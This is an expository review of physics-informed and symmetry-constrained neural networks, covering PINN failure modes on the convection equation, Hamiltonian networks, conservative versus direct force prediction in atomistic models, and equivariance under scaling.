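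*Ensembling Differentiable Process-based and Data-driven Models with Diverse Meteorological Forcing Datasets* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) averages the predictions of an LSTM and a process-based model, since the two kinds of model make different errors. The process-based model keeps the buckets and equations of a conceptual model, but a neural network sets its parameters. The averaged prediction need not conserve water, because the LSTM doesn't, so a reader can follow the water only through the process-based model and not through the combined forecast.

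## Neural networks trained to obey a differential equation

Many physical laws are differential equations, which relate how fast something changes in time to how it varies in space. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) learns to satisfy such an equation through a penalty in its training loss. This is a soft constraint, unlike the water balance built into the water-conserving river networks. A reader knows which law the PINN's predictions should follow, but not how the network calculates them.

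### A network that stands for the solution

The convection equation describes something that a steady current carries along, such as dye in a stream. If u(x, t) is how far the concentration of dye at position x and time t lies above or below average, and β is the speed of the current, the equation is

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0.

In the standard test, the dye travels round a ring of length 2π from t = 0 to t = 1, starting from u(x, 0) = sin x. The solution is the starting wave shifted by βt, or sin(x − βt). Its time derivative is −β cos(x − βt) and its space derivative is cos(x − βt), so the two terms of the equation cancel.

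A PINN takes x and t as inputs and outputs an estimate û(x, t). Software can differentiate this output exactly, just as it differentiates the loss during ordinary training. The designer picks a set of points in space and time, called collocation points, and trains the network to minimise

average of (û(x, 0) − sin x)² + λ · average of (∂û/∂t + β ∂û/∂x)² + average of (û(0, t) − û(2π, t))².

The first term compares the network's output with the starting wave. The second, weighted by λ, squares the residual, which is the amount by which the network violates the equation at each collocation point. The third penalises any mismatch between the two ends of the ring. Training needs no measurements of the dye at later times.

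The true solution makes all three terms zero, so the law adds no approximation error, and the problem contains no noise. If a PINN gets the answer wrong, the network must be too small, training must have missed the best weights, or checking the equation at a limited number of points must have allowed a wrong solution.

### Errors at higher speeds

In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) trained small PINNs on this problem at different speeds, with at least ten random starts for each speed. They measured relative error, the size of the error divided by the size of the true solution. A network that predicts zero everywhere has a relative error of 100%.

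| Speed β | Ordinary training | Raising β gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | not reported |
| 10 | 1.1% | not reported |
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

They raised the speed β gradually, training a network at a low value, then using its weights as the starting point for a slightly higher one, and so on. The network had the same design throughout, so it was large enough to represent the solution even at β = 40. Approximation error therefore did not cause the failures in ordinary training.

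Solving in time steps also helped, though less. The network learns the solution over a short stretch of time, and its prediction at the end becomes the starting condition for the next. In a separate comparison with 10,000 collocation points, Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that steps of 0.1 reduced the error from 74% to 10.5% at β = 30 and from 83% to 24% at β = 40. Halving the step length raised the error at β = 30 to 21%, perhaps because errors carry over from each step to the next. On an equation for a chemical reaction, time steps reduced the error from 98% to 7%.

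To see why ordinary training failed, Krishnapriyan and colleagues plotted the loss landscape, which shows how the loss changes as the trained weights move in the two directions where it curves most. The surface was smooth at β = 1, with plotted losses reaching about 200. At higher speeds it became irregular and much steeper, and plotted losses reached about 400,000 at β = 40. Some of that increase arises because the squared residual contains β². Reducing λ made the surface simpler, but the equation then had little effect on the network, and none of the values they tried solved the problem.

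### How a wrong solution can have a low loss

At β = 50, a common test case, the wave travels round the ring about eight times. Suppose a network lets it shrink a little on each lap:

û(x, t) = A(x − βt) · sin(x − βt),

where A is 1 when x − βt is positive, falls in a straight line to 0 at x − βt = −26.5, and stays at 0 beyond that. This function matches the starting wave exactly. It also satisfies the convection equation, as any function of x − βt alone does. It violates only the condition that the two ends of the ring match, because the height of the wave differs between them by up to 24% of its original value.

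This mismatch, squared and averaged, adds only about 0.014 to the loss, whereas predicting zero everywhere gives a loss of 0.5. Yet the wave is gone soon after the halfway point, and the relative error is 76%. *FP64 is All You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports very close figures for networks that failed at this speed, with an average loss of 0.0133 and a relative error of 76%. Those networks may have failed in some other way, but the calculation shows that a useless solution can have a loss only very slightly higher than that of the correct one.

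Higher speeds make this worse because the wave completes more laps and has to shrink less on each one. The mismatches are squared, so many small ones add much less to the loss than one large one. At β = 1 the wave covers less than a sixth of a lap, so it cannot fade this way.

### Why high frequencies take longest to learn

The spectral bias that makes image classifiers slow to pick up fine detail also affects PINNs. A theory of training dynamics gives a mathematical account of it. Let e be the list of a network's errors at all the training points. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, the errors change according to

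de/dτ = −K e,

where τ is training time and K is a matrix called the neural tangent kernel. Each entry of K describes how strongly a change in the weights that corrects the error at one point also affects the prediction at another.

In *When and why PINNs fail to train*, Wang, Yu and Perdikaris (2020) derived this matrix for PINNs. For a simple equation and a network with one hidden layer, they proved that K stays almost constant during training if the layer is wide enough. The errors can then be split into patterns, each shrinking as exp(−κτ) at its own rate κ. A pattern with κ = 1 falls to 1% of its original size after 4.6 units of training time, while one with κ = 0.01 takes 460. The patterns that oscillate fastest have the lowest rates, so the network learns them last. In the convection problem, the dye at any fixed point oscillates faster as β rises.

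A PINN has a further difficulty because its loss has several terms. Wang and colleagues found that the error in the equation and the error at the boundaries can shrink at very different rates, and they used these rates to weight the terms.

The theory describes plain gradient descent, but most of the experiments in this section use L-BFGS, an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the curvature of the loss. L-BFGS makes faster progress than gradient descent in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so the theory's rates do not apply directly to these experiments.

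### Ill-conditioning and unbalanced gradients

Researchers disagree about why PINNs fail. Krishnapriyan and colleagues point to an ill-conditioned optimisation problem, in which some changes to the weights raise the loss steeply and others barely affect it. The optimiser has to take small steps to avoid overshooting in the steep directions, so it makes little progress in the flat ones. They estimate that the ill-conditioning of the convection penalty grows as (βN)², where N is the number of grid points across the ring, so raising β from 1 to 50 makes it 2,500 times worse. They consider ill-conditioning only one of several factors, because an ill-conditioned equation can still have a solution that is easy to learn.

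In *Inverse Dirichlet weighting enables reliable training of physics informed neural networks*, Maddu and colleagues (2022) give another explanation. They argue that terms of the loss with high derivatives or high frequencies can dominate the gradient, so that training neglects the others. Differentiating a wave of frequency k multiplies its height by k, so a wave of frequency 10 is 100 times as high in the second derivative and contributes 10,000 times as much to a squared error. They tested their argument by training a network to match a function and its first four derivatives. With equal weights, training optimised almost only the fit to the fourth derivative. When they reweighted the terms so that their gradients varied by similar amounts, the error fell by orders of magnitude, to about the level achieved with weights calculated to be nearly optimal.

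Basir and Senocak (2022), in *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks*, reached a similar diagnosis by training two networks of the same design, one with a physics-informed loss and one directly on data. They attribute the first network's poor performance to the very different sizes of the boundary and equation terms in its loss. Unequal terms cannot fully explain the convection failures, though, because the failures remained when Krishnapriyan and colleagues changed the weight of the equation term.

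### Too few decimal places

Xu and colleagues propose rounding as a simpler cause. Most neural networks use single-precision numbers, which cannot distinguish 1 from 1.00000005. The usual version of L-BFGS stops when its progress falls below 10⁻⁷, roughly the limit of single precision. It may therefore stop on a nearly flat part of the loss when it could still improve.

They took a network that had failed at β = 50 in single precision and continued training it in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits instead of seven. The loss fell only slightly, but the error dropped steeply. This is evidence against the common belief that failed networks are trapped behind a barrier of high loss, and it fits the example of the fading wave. When Xu and colleagues trained networks in double precision from the start, the average relative error at β = 50 fell from 76% to 0.7%.

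*Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (He and Yuan, 2026), a preregistered study, found a smaller benefit. At β = 50, double precision raised the number of plain networks with an error below 5% from zero to one out of five. This count understates the improvement, because all five errors were between 80% and 101% in single precision and four were 8% or lower in double precision. On the reaction equation, double precision brought all five errors to between 4% and 7%, but again only one was below 5%.

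In separate runs at β = 50, He and Yuan varied the stopping threshold. At 10⁻⁷, the median error was about 100% in both single and double precision. At 10⁻⁹, it fell to 72% in single precision and 31% in double, although the double-precision runs took 43 minutes instead of two. Early stopping therefore affects the error, but higher precision alone does not always prevent it.

He and Yuan also tested a more elaborate network that predicts short overlapping sequences, with an added penalty when the sequences disagree. Two of five networks succeeded with the penalty in single precision and three in double, while none succeeded without it. Switching to double precision made some random starts succeed but made another fail, raising its error from 5% to 129%, so a single run is weak evidence about the effect of either the penalty or double precision.

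### Overfitting to the sampled points

A PINN can also satisfy the equation at its collocation points and violate it everywhere else. This is estimation error, even without noise, because the network has learned from a limited sample. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, looked for it by calculating the loss at thousands of points that the network had not trained on. This check is routine in the rest of machine learning, but they had not seen it in earlier work on PINNs.

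They trained a network at β = 50 in single precision with 800 points, 400 of them inside the domain. The loss fell at the training points but stayed high at other points. A plot of the residual showed dips at the collocation points and large values between them. If the 400 points form a 20-by-20 grid, the wave moves about 0.42 of a wavelength between one row of points and the next, enough for the residual to grow large between them. On the 101-by-101 grid that Xu and colleagues used, it moves only 0.08 of a wavelength.

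Andersen and Matsubara then added L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squares of the network's weights like the one in ridge regression. The network learned the wave with the same 800 points, still in single precision. An L1 penalty, the kind used in the lasso, also stopped the overfitting but left a large error. Andersen and Matsubara suspect that making the network sparse took away too much of its flexibility.

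A third penalty, on the slope of the residual, worked best. It stops a network from lowering the residual at one point while leaving it high nearby. The table below compares relative errors on four standard test equations. Xu and colleagues used more than 10,000 points per equation to produce the first two columns of errors.

| Equation | Single precision | Double precision | Double precision with slope penalty | Points used with slope penalty |
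|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection (β = 50) | 76% | 0.7% | 0.0005% | 800 |
| Reaction | 98% | 5.0% | 0.003% | 456 |
| Wave | 28% | 0.8% | 0.04% | 444 |
| Allen–Cahn | 97% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 4,396 |

The penalty doesn't account for all of the improvement, because Andersen and Matsubara also used a different network and let L-BFGS run for up to a million iterations. Separate tests isolate the effect of the number of points. On the wave equation, training in double precision succeeded with Xu and colleagues' dense grid but failed with 144 interior points. Adding the slope penalty to the 144-point run made it succeed. Work at Berkeley Lab found that moving collocation points during training to where the model's errors are larger can greatly improve accuracy.

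Overfitting does not explain every failure. On the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how mixed materials separate, the loss in single precision stayed high at both the training and test points. Andersen and Matsubara regard this as an optimisation problem, and double precision solved it. The fading wave satisfies the equation between the training points as well as at them, so it is not overfitting either, and a denser grid would not expose it.

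The explanations are therefore compatible, because a network trained on few points can find a wrong solution that fits all of them, and one trained on many may still stop on a nearly flat part of the loss before it reaches the right solution. Mahoney, Yan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML*, which studies several kinds of scientific model. They find three distinct training regimes and no optimisation method that works well in all of them.

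### What a failed network represents inside

Neither the loss nor the weights of a PINN show whether it has learned its equation. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) examined the internal activations of 36 PINNs trained on 12 equations. It used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a combination of many features, only some of which are active at a time. It also tested whether a weighted sum of the activations could reproduce each term of the equation.

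In successful networks, a weighted sum of the last layer's activations could often approximate a term of the equation. For one version of Burgers' equation, which describes how a shock wave forms, such a sum explained 99% of the variation in the diffusion term. For untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, the figure was mostly below 15%. A simple formula using position, time and the network's output explained only 36%, so the layer held information about the term that was not easy to get from the prediction.

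Networks that failed had lost most of this structure. For convection at β = 30, where the error was 98%, one feature correlated with x − 30t, the quantity that determines the true solution, but only because it varied with time. In that problem 30t varies far more than x, and the correlation disappeared once Patil and colleagues removed the influence of time.

This finding describes the failure but doesn't identify its cause, since a network can predict no wave without representing the wave's derivatives. It is also hard to use as a warning. Patil and colleagues compared the activations with independently obtained reference solutions, and anyone with a reference solution can measure the error directly. Checking the loss at new points takes less work, but it would miss the fading wave.

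### Comparison with numerical solvers

The relevant comparison for a PINN is with an ordinary numerical solver. Most constrained models can be compared with the same model without the constraint, but a PINN without its equation would have only the starting wave and the boundary condition to learn from. A solver for the convection equation can split the starting wave into frequencies and shift each one by βt, which gives the exact answer in one step for any wave speed. For harder equations, engineers often use the finite element method, which divides the domain into small cells and solves for a simple function in each.

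*Can Physics-Informed Neural Networks beat the Finite Element Method?* (Grossmann, Komorowska and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on three equations in up to three dimensions. The networks did not outperform the finite element method when solution time and accuracy were considered together.

The wider literature on machine learning for such equations overstates its success. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed studies that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluids. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, 60 had compared their method with a weak one. Some used an inefficient solver. Others compared the speed of a rough machine-learning method with that of a highly accurate solver, although solvers can also run faster at lower accuracy. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten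 of the comparisons with stronger solvers, the solver performed better in seven.

McGreivy and Hakim left PINNs out of the figure of 60 out of 76 because earlier work had already established that standard solvers beat them, often by orders of magnitude in speed, when the equation and its starting conditions are fully known. The new training methods have made PINNs much more accurate since then, but training them for up to a million iterations is still a slow way to solve a one-dimensional equation.

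### Finding unknown coefficients

The equation is more useful when part of it is unknown and measurements are scarce. In an inverse problem, the designer infers a coefficient such as β from data. The designer adds a loss term for the difference between the network's output and the measurements, and training adjusts β along with the weights.

Suppose the starting wave is known, β lies between 0 and 60, and a sensor at x = 0 gives exact readings. At t = 0.1 it reads −0.48. The solution there is −sin(0.1β), so β must be about 5 or about 26.4. If the reading at t = 0.2 is −0.84, β must be 5, because 26.4 would give +0.84. The two readings therefore determine the concentration at every place and time. Without the law, the same readings would give a network almost no information about the rest of the ring. The law reduces estimation error here, as conservation of water did for catchments with short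 records.

Training can still go wrong in the ways already described. In a test with four unknown coefficients, Maddu and colleagues found that weighting the terms of the loss equally gave poor estimates of both the coefficients and the function. Balancing the gradients made both estimates far more accurate.

Numerical solvers can also handle inverse problems by trying different coefficients until the solution matches the data. McGreivy and Hakim accept that PINNs have had some success with such problems but find that they do not seem to outperform grid-based methods. A PINN may still be more convenient, since it needs no grid and uses nearly the same program whether or not the coefficients are known. It may also suit equations with many dimensions, where grids become impractical because 100 points along each of ten dimensions make 10²⁰ points.

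### Replacing the penalty with a strict constraint

Several of these training problems arise because the equation is a penalty that competes with other terms. Geoffrey Négiar, with Michael Mahoney and Aditi Krishnapriyan, who had both worked on the 2021 study of failures, developed a network layer that imposes the equation more strictly. According to Berkeley Lab, the network learns a family of functions, and the layer then solves an optimisation problem to find the weighted sum of them that best meets the constraint.

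The method applies to linear equations, for which any weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. For the convection equation without its boundary condition, for example, the family might contain sin(x − βt) and cos(x − βt). Every weighted sum of the two satisfies the equation, so the layer only has to compute the weights that match the starting wave, which it does directly. Training is easier because it only has to produce useful functions.

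Krishnapriyan reported that this approach had lower error than the penalty and converged much faster to the correct solution. The network also learns how solutions depend on the equation's coefficients, so one trained model can solve many versions of a problem. That could justify the computation used for training if an engineer needs thousands of solutions, although a fair comparison would have to include an efficient numerical solver.

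The layer can satisfy the equation only if some combination of the functions in its family does. Otherwise it can do no better than the closest combination, whereas the river networks conserve water whatever their weights. The layer also takes more work to build and more computation at each step. Krishnapriyan and colleagues warned in their 2021 study that hard constraints can require a lot of computation and do not guarantee better results.

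## Energy conservation and rotational symmetry in models of motion and molecules

A physics-informed network needs a known equation, but often a designer knows only a general property of the physical law, such as that it conserves energy or works the same way in every direction. The designer can build that property into a network as a hard constraint, and the network can learn the rest during training.

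### Learning an energy instead of a motion

In the 19th century, William Hamilton showed that a single function can describe how a mechanical system moves. If q is an object's position, p is its momentum and H(q, p) is its total energy, then

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

An ordinary network for predicting motion outputs the two rates of change directly. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, instead trained a network to output one number, H. Software differentiates H to get the two rates, and training reduces the gap between these and the measured rates. Along the predicted motion, H changes at the rate

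(∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0,

so the network conserves its learned energy whatever its weights.

For a weight on a spring, with mass and stiffness both equal to 1, H is (q² + p²)/2. The equations become dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q, and the weight swings back and forth forever. Suppose an ordinary network predicts p − 0.01q and −q − 0.01p instead. Its error is always only 1% of the true rate of change, but the energy shrinks by 2% per unit of time, leaving about 13% after 16 swings. A Hamiltonian network cannot make this mistake, but it could make the weight swing 1% too fast. After 16 swings, the weight would still have the right energy but would be about a sixth of a cycle ahead.

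The table gives some of Greydanus and colleagues' results, multiplied by 1,000. Test loss measures the error in the predicted rates of change at single moments. Energy error is the mean squared error in total energy over a long simulation.

| System | Test loss, ordinary | Test loss, Hamiltonian | Energy error, ordinary | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated spring | 37 | 36 | 170 | 0.38 |
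| Simulated pendulum | 35 | 36 | 42 | 25 |
| Two orbiting bodies | 0.030 | 0.0028 | 63 | 0.039 |
| Real pendulum | 2.2 | 6.0 | 390 | 14 |

On the spring, the two networks had almost the same test loss, but the Hamiltonian network's energy error was about 450 times smaller.

The real pendulum slowly lost energy to a little friction, which the Hamiltonian network cannot represent. Its test loss was almost three times the ordinary network's. Its training loss was more than three times as high, which points to approximation error. But its energy error was much smaller, because ignoring friction caused less error than the ordinary network's drift. The constraint improved the long simulation despite being slightly false, although this evidence comes from one recording of one pendulum.

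### Which part of the design helped

Energy conservation is the obvious explanation for these gains. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, using simulated frictionless pendulums with several links or springs. They compared Hamiltonian networks with neural ODEs, which output rates of change without an energy function, and ran each prediction for 20 times the length used in training.

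The Hamiltonian networks predicted the motion better than the neural ODEs, but among models with the same prediction error, they violated energy conservation just as much. A Hamiltonian network conserves the energy function it has learned, which can differ from the true one. Training matches only the function's slopes, and small errors in slope can add up to a large error in energy.

This comparison is inconclusive, since conserving energy might have caused the lower prediction error. Gruver and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pushed the neural ODEs towards Hamiltonian motion. Even at its best strength, the penalty barely improved the predictions.

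Most of the gain came from a much simpler assumption. Many Hamiltonian networks split the energy into a part due to motion and a part due to position, which ties the change in position to the velocity and leaves the network only the acceleration to learn. Neural ODEs matched the Hamiltonian networks on many systems when Gruver and colleagues built in the rule that velocity is the rate of change of position.

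A gap remained for pendulums described by the angles of their joints. The formula for such a pendulum's energy is much shorter than the one for its acceleration, so the energy is easier to learn. The gap disappeared for pendulums on springs, which were described by ordinary coordinates. On a magnetic pendulum and a spinning rotor, however, plain neural ODEs beat both of the more structured designs.

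The velocity rule also holds for systems that lose energy. When Gruver and colleagues added drag to the pendulums, the plain Hamiltonian networks fitted the data poorly. Neural ODEs with the velocity rule did about as well as Hamiltonian networks extended with a term for outside forces, and used a fraction of the parameters.

The researchers then tested simulated walking and hopping robots, whose motors add energy and whose feet strike the ground. The Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot, and neural ODEs with the velocity rule did best. Gruver and colleagues think the Hamiltonian networks could in principle have learned these motions, but the networks had trouble fitting even the training data. If so, much of the loss in accuracy was due to optimisation error.

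### Forces on atoms

Energy conservation is a safer assumption for an isolated group of atoms, which has no friction. Chemists simulate such a group by calculating the force on every atom, working out where the atoms will be about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) later, and repeating. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so researchers train networks on their results to predict forces far more quickly.

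A designer can build two separate physical properties into such a network. The first is equivariance. A model f is equivariant if

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

for every rotation g. If someone turns a water molecule by 90 degrees, the predicted forces turn by 90 degrees too. (The energy should stay the same, a special case called invariance.)

The second property is that the forces are conservative, which means that they are the gradient of an energy V:

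force on atom j = −∂V/∂r_j,

where r_j is the atom's position. Moving the atoms round any closed path and back to the start then takes no net work.

A force can be equivariant without being conservative. Suppose a particle circles a point on a spring, and a faulty model adds a sideways push equal to 0.1% of the spring's pull. The push turns with the particle, so the force is equivariant. But the push always points along the direction of travel, so the particle's energy keeps growing, doubling about every 110 laps.

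Many recent networks nevertheless predict forces directly, without an energy function. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) estimate in *The dark side of the forces* that this makes simulation two to three times faster and training about three times faster, because the computer does not have to differentiate the energy.

When both kinds of model were trained on liquid water using a network design called PET, the direct model's force error was 24.8 units, compared with 19.4 for the conservative one, so the constraint reduced error on this dataset. One possible reason is that a direct model predicts the force on an atom from that atom's surroundings alone, while the conservative model's gradient also depends on the surroundings of neighbouring atoms. However, *ADAPT* (2025) reports a direct-force model that outperformed leading conservative ones on its target benchmarks.

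### Simulations that heat up

Small sideways errors matter more in a simulation than in a test of single arrangements. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti measured these errors with a ratio λ, which is 0 for a conservative force and 1 for a force with no conservative part. For the particle on the spring, λ is about 0.001. For water, it was 0.004 with the direct PET model and 0.015 with Orb-v2, a general-purpose model that also predicts forces directly.

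They then simulated water at 300 kelvin with no exchange of heat, so the temperature should have stayed roughly constant. It did with conservative forces, but with the direct PET model the water warmed by about 7 kelvin per picosecond (a thousand femtoseconds), fast enough to pass its normal boiling point in about ten picoseconds. Useful simulations often last a hundred times longer. Orb-v2 heated the water ten times faster than PET did, although it had not been trained on this water dataset.

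A thermostat, a rule that adjusts the atoms' speeds during the simulation, can remove the extra heat. The table shows how far average temperatures differed from 300 kelvin with the thermostat on.

| Forces and thermostat | All atoms | Hydrogen | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, weak thermostat on each atom | +12.8 | +11.2 | +16.2 |
| Direct, strong thermostat on each atom | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
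| Direct, thermostat on total energy of motion | +0.3 | −4.4 | +9.9 |
| Conservative, thermostat on total energy of motion | +0.1 | −0.4 | +1.0 |

The strong thermostat on each atom corrected the temperature but made the atoms spread through the liquid about five times more slowly. A simulation would then need roughly five times as many steps to explore the same range of arrangements, which more than cancels the time saved by predicting forces directly. The thermostat on the whole system left the atoms' movement closer to normal, but only the average temperature was right, with oxygen too hot and hydrogen too cold.

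Direct forces can still save time when combined with conservative ones. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti trained one network to predict both, used direct forces at most steps, and corrected them with conservative forces at every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and the run took about 20% longer than one with direct forces alone.

Deriving forces from an energy gradient does not guarantee stable energy either, because the energy function must also be smooth. Some models consider only a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbours, so the predicted energy jumps when one neighbour replaces another. *Orb-v3* (2025) found that this limit caused energy drift even in a conservative model, although the largest drift came from a direct model with the same limit. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) simulated seven molecules for 100 picoseconds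 each and found that gradient forces conserved energy only after the researchers made neighbour selection smooth. In the conservative models of *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026), energy drift depended mainly on how fully training had converged, and little on how the model cut off distant atoms.

A standard test compares predicted and true forces one arrangement at a time, so it can miss errors that build up over thousands of simulation steps. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, found that direct-force models often performed worse in practical calculations than conservative models with equal or higher test error. Judged by test error alone, the energy-conservation constraint would have appeared to bring no benefit, or even to reduce accuracy.

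### Which properties a network can learn from examples

A designer who leaves a symmetry out of a model's architecture can try to teach the model that symmetry through data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues estimated how many copies the model would need to learn each symmetry, assuming that the energy can change noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström (a hundred-millionth of a millimetre).

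For rotations, they imagined an atom 4 ångströms from the centre. It can lie anywhere on a sphere of area 4π × 4² square ångströms, which holds about 20,000 patches of 0.1 by 0.1 ångström. A large dataset can cover that many orientations, especially since similar groups of atoms already appear in it at different angles. Covering mirror images takes only two copies of each structure. But a model that treated 30 neighbouring atoms differently depending on their order in the input would need 30! copies, a number with 33 digits. Almost all networks for atoms are therefore built to ignore that order.

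Unlike rotational symmetry, energy conservation can't be taught with a single transformed copy of an example, because it concerns how the forces change from one arrangement to the next. A designer could penalise λ during training, but calculating it for every example would take too long. This is a good reason to treat energy conservation and rotational symmetry differently, as several recent models do. For example, *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes a model that learns rotational symmetry through its training objective but still calculates forces as the gradient of an energy.

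A model that learns rotational symmetry, rather than having it built in, will break it slightly. For example, one of titanium's crystal forms, with an atom at the centre of each cube, is unstable at low temperature, but the forces on its atoms cancel out. An equivariant model predicts zero force there, so a search for a stable structure leaves it unchanged. Small errors in the unconstrained PET model upset this balance, and the structure settled into a more stable one. That may be useful, but it can cause errors in software that relies on the original symmetry. When Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues relaxed about 257,000 crystals with conservative forces, 70% kept their starting symmetry under a strict tolerance and 88% under a looser one. With direct forces, the figures were 16% and 81%.

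### The effect of more data and computation

Early results suggested that building rotational symmetry into a network had a large benefit. NequIP, an equivariant model that Simon Batzner and colleagues published in 2022, became known for needing little data, and its error also fell faster than that of less symmetric models as the dataset grew. The benefit might still disappear with enough data if a network can learn rotations from examples.

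*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one of similar design on simulations of solid objects that fall and collide. With little data the equivariant model did much better, but the standard transformer matched it when trained with data augmentation for thousands of passes over the same examples.

They then gave both models practically unlimited data and varied the number of calculations, C, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹. The lowest loss each model could reach followed these curves:

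standard: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant model's loss was about half as high throughout. On the first curve, halving the loss takes about 13 times as many calculations (2^(1/0.268)). This count is idealised, however. Brehmer and colleagues found that two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, partly because the equivariant model ran less efficiently on their hardware. That difference could cancel most of the equivariant model's advantage.

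The exponents are too uncertain to show whether the gap would close with more computation. If the central estimates were exact, the curves would meet near 10²⁷ calculations, a hundred million times as many as in the largest test.

In the same year, AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules attached to them, dropped built-in rotational symmetry. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit from equivariant designs and used augmentation instead. Predicting a structure doesn't require applying forces millions of times in a row, so this result provides little evidence about energy conservation.

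Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, reached the opposite conclusion for forces on atoms. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular arrangements. The table uses their fitted exponents to show how much of the error would remain after a tenfold increase in computation, or in data when data are the bottleneck.

| Network | How it represents geometry | Error left, 10× data | Error left, 10× computation |
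|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | No built-in rotational symmetry | 49% | 72% |
| EGNN | Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 41% | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 32% | 56% |
| eSEN | More detailed shapes that rotate with the molecule | 18% | 40% |

If these trends continue, the benefit of built-in symmetry grows with scale. The ranking also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured computation in hours of processor time, which answers the objection about slow hardware. A soft version of the constraint, which penalised the plain network for inconsistent predictions on five rotated copies of each molecule, took six times the computation but left the exponent for computation unchanged.

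The four networks differ in more than symmetry, so symmetry may not explain the whole gap. Raising the level of geometric detail within eSEN alone also improved its exponent, which is stronger evidence that symmetry helps. But the plain network may have been a weak baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used it because ordinary transformers became unstable on this task. PET, which has no built-in rotational symmetry, uses transformers within each atom's neighbourhood and still trains successfully on large datasets.

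### Large atomistic models on both sides

Results are more even among the largest models. On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable crystals, F1 measures how well a model separates stable crystals from unstable ones. The vibration error measures how far off its predictions are for properties that depend on the crystal's vibrations. The figures come from Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues and from *UMA* (2025), which describes a family of equivariant models.

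| Model | Rotational symmetry | F1 (higher is better) | Vibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMA-M-1.1 | Built in | 0.929 | 0.176 |
| eSEN | Built in | 0.925 | 0.170 |
| PET | Learned | 0.924 | 0.119 |
| UMA-S-1.2 | Built in | 0.921 | 0.129 |
| NequIP (recent version) | Built in | 0.906 | 0.125 |
| Orb-v3 | Learned | 0.905 | 0.210 |

PET is close to the top on the first measure and best on the second. It has 730 million parameters and needed more passes through the data than equivariant models usually do, though each pass took less computation. Its scores come from averaging predictions over many rotations of each crystal, which restores most of the missing symmetry.

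On a separate set of molecules, PET had a lower energy error than eSEN in all seven categories. Its force error was lower in five and higher in the other two, water and amino acids in water. At this scale, a designer can therefore leave out rotational symmetry with little or no loss of accuracy. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's trends might still favour equivariant models at larger scales, but a benchmark of finished models cannot test that.

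Energy conservation has held up better. PET was first trained to predict forces directly, which is faster, and then to compute them as gradients of its energy in the final stage. The UMA models in the table passed a test of energy conservation in simulation. Orb-v2 only predicted forces directly, but according to *Are Universal Potentials Ready for Alkali-Ion Battery Kinetics?* (2026), Orb-v3 comes in both direct and energy-gradient versions.

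### When the symmetry is wrong

Training on more data can remove the need to build a correct symmetry into a model, but it can't fix the errors that an incorrect symmetry causes. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, the source of the upside-down 6 and 9 example, distinguishes three cases. A symmetry is correct at an input if the transformed input also occurs in the data and its right answer is the one the symmetry requires, incorrect if the transformed input occurs but has a different right answer, and extrinsic if the transformed input never occurs.

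An incorrect symmetry sets a minimum error in the same way as an incomplete list of concepts does. If a model's answer must stay the same under some transformation, all the inputs that the transformation turns into one another form a group that gets a single answer, so

error ≥ sum over groups of (probability of the group − probability of its most common label).

The molecule carvone has two mirror-image forms, one smelling of spearmint and the other of caraway. A classifier that ignores reflections must predict the same smell for both. If 60% of the samples smell of spearmint and 40% of caraway, it gets at least 40% wrong. The same symmetry is correct for predicting energy, because the two forms have equal energies.

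When a model must predict one number for a whole group, the best prediction is the group's average, and the minimum squared error is the variance within the group. We can use this to calculate the error from ignoring friction. In a Hamiltonian model with a fixed mass and separate kinetic and potential energies, the force depends only on position. Suppose an object passes the same point equally often in each direction at speed v, with a drag of cv against its motion. The true drag is −cv one way and +cv the other. The model must predict the same force for both, so its best prediction is zero drag, and its squared error is at least c²v².

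Accuracy on real data may be better than the bound suggests. On printed digits, a network whose output did not change under quarter turns and reflections recognised 63% of the 6s and 76% of the 9s instead of the expected half, probably because an upside-down 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. On handwritten digits, the same constraint lowered accuracy on 2s from 98.6% to 91.8%, because a flipped 2 can look like a 5.

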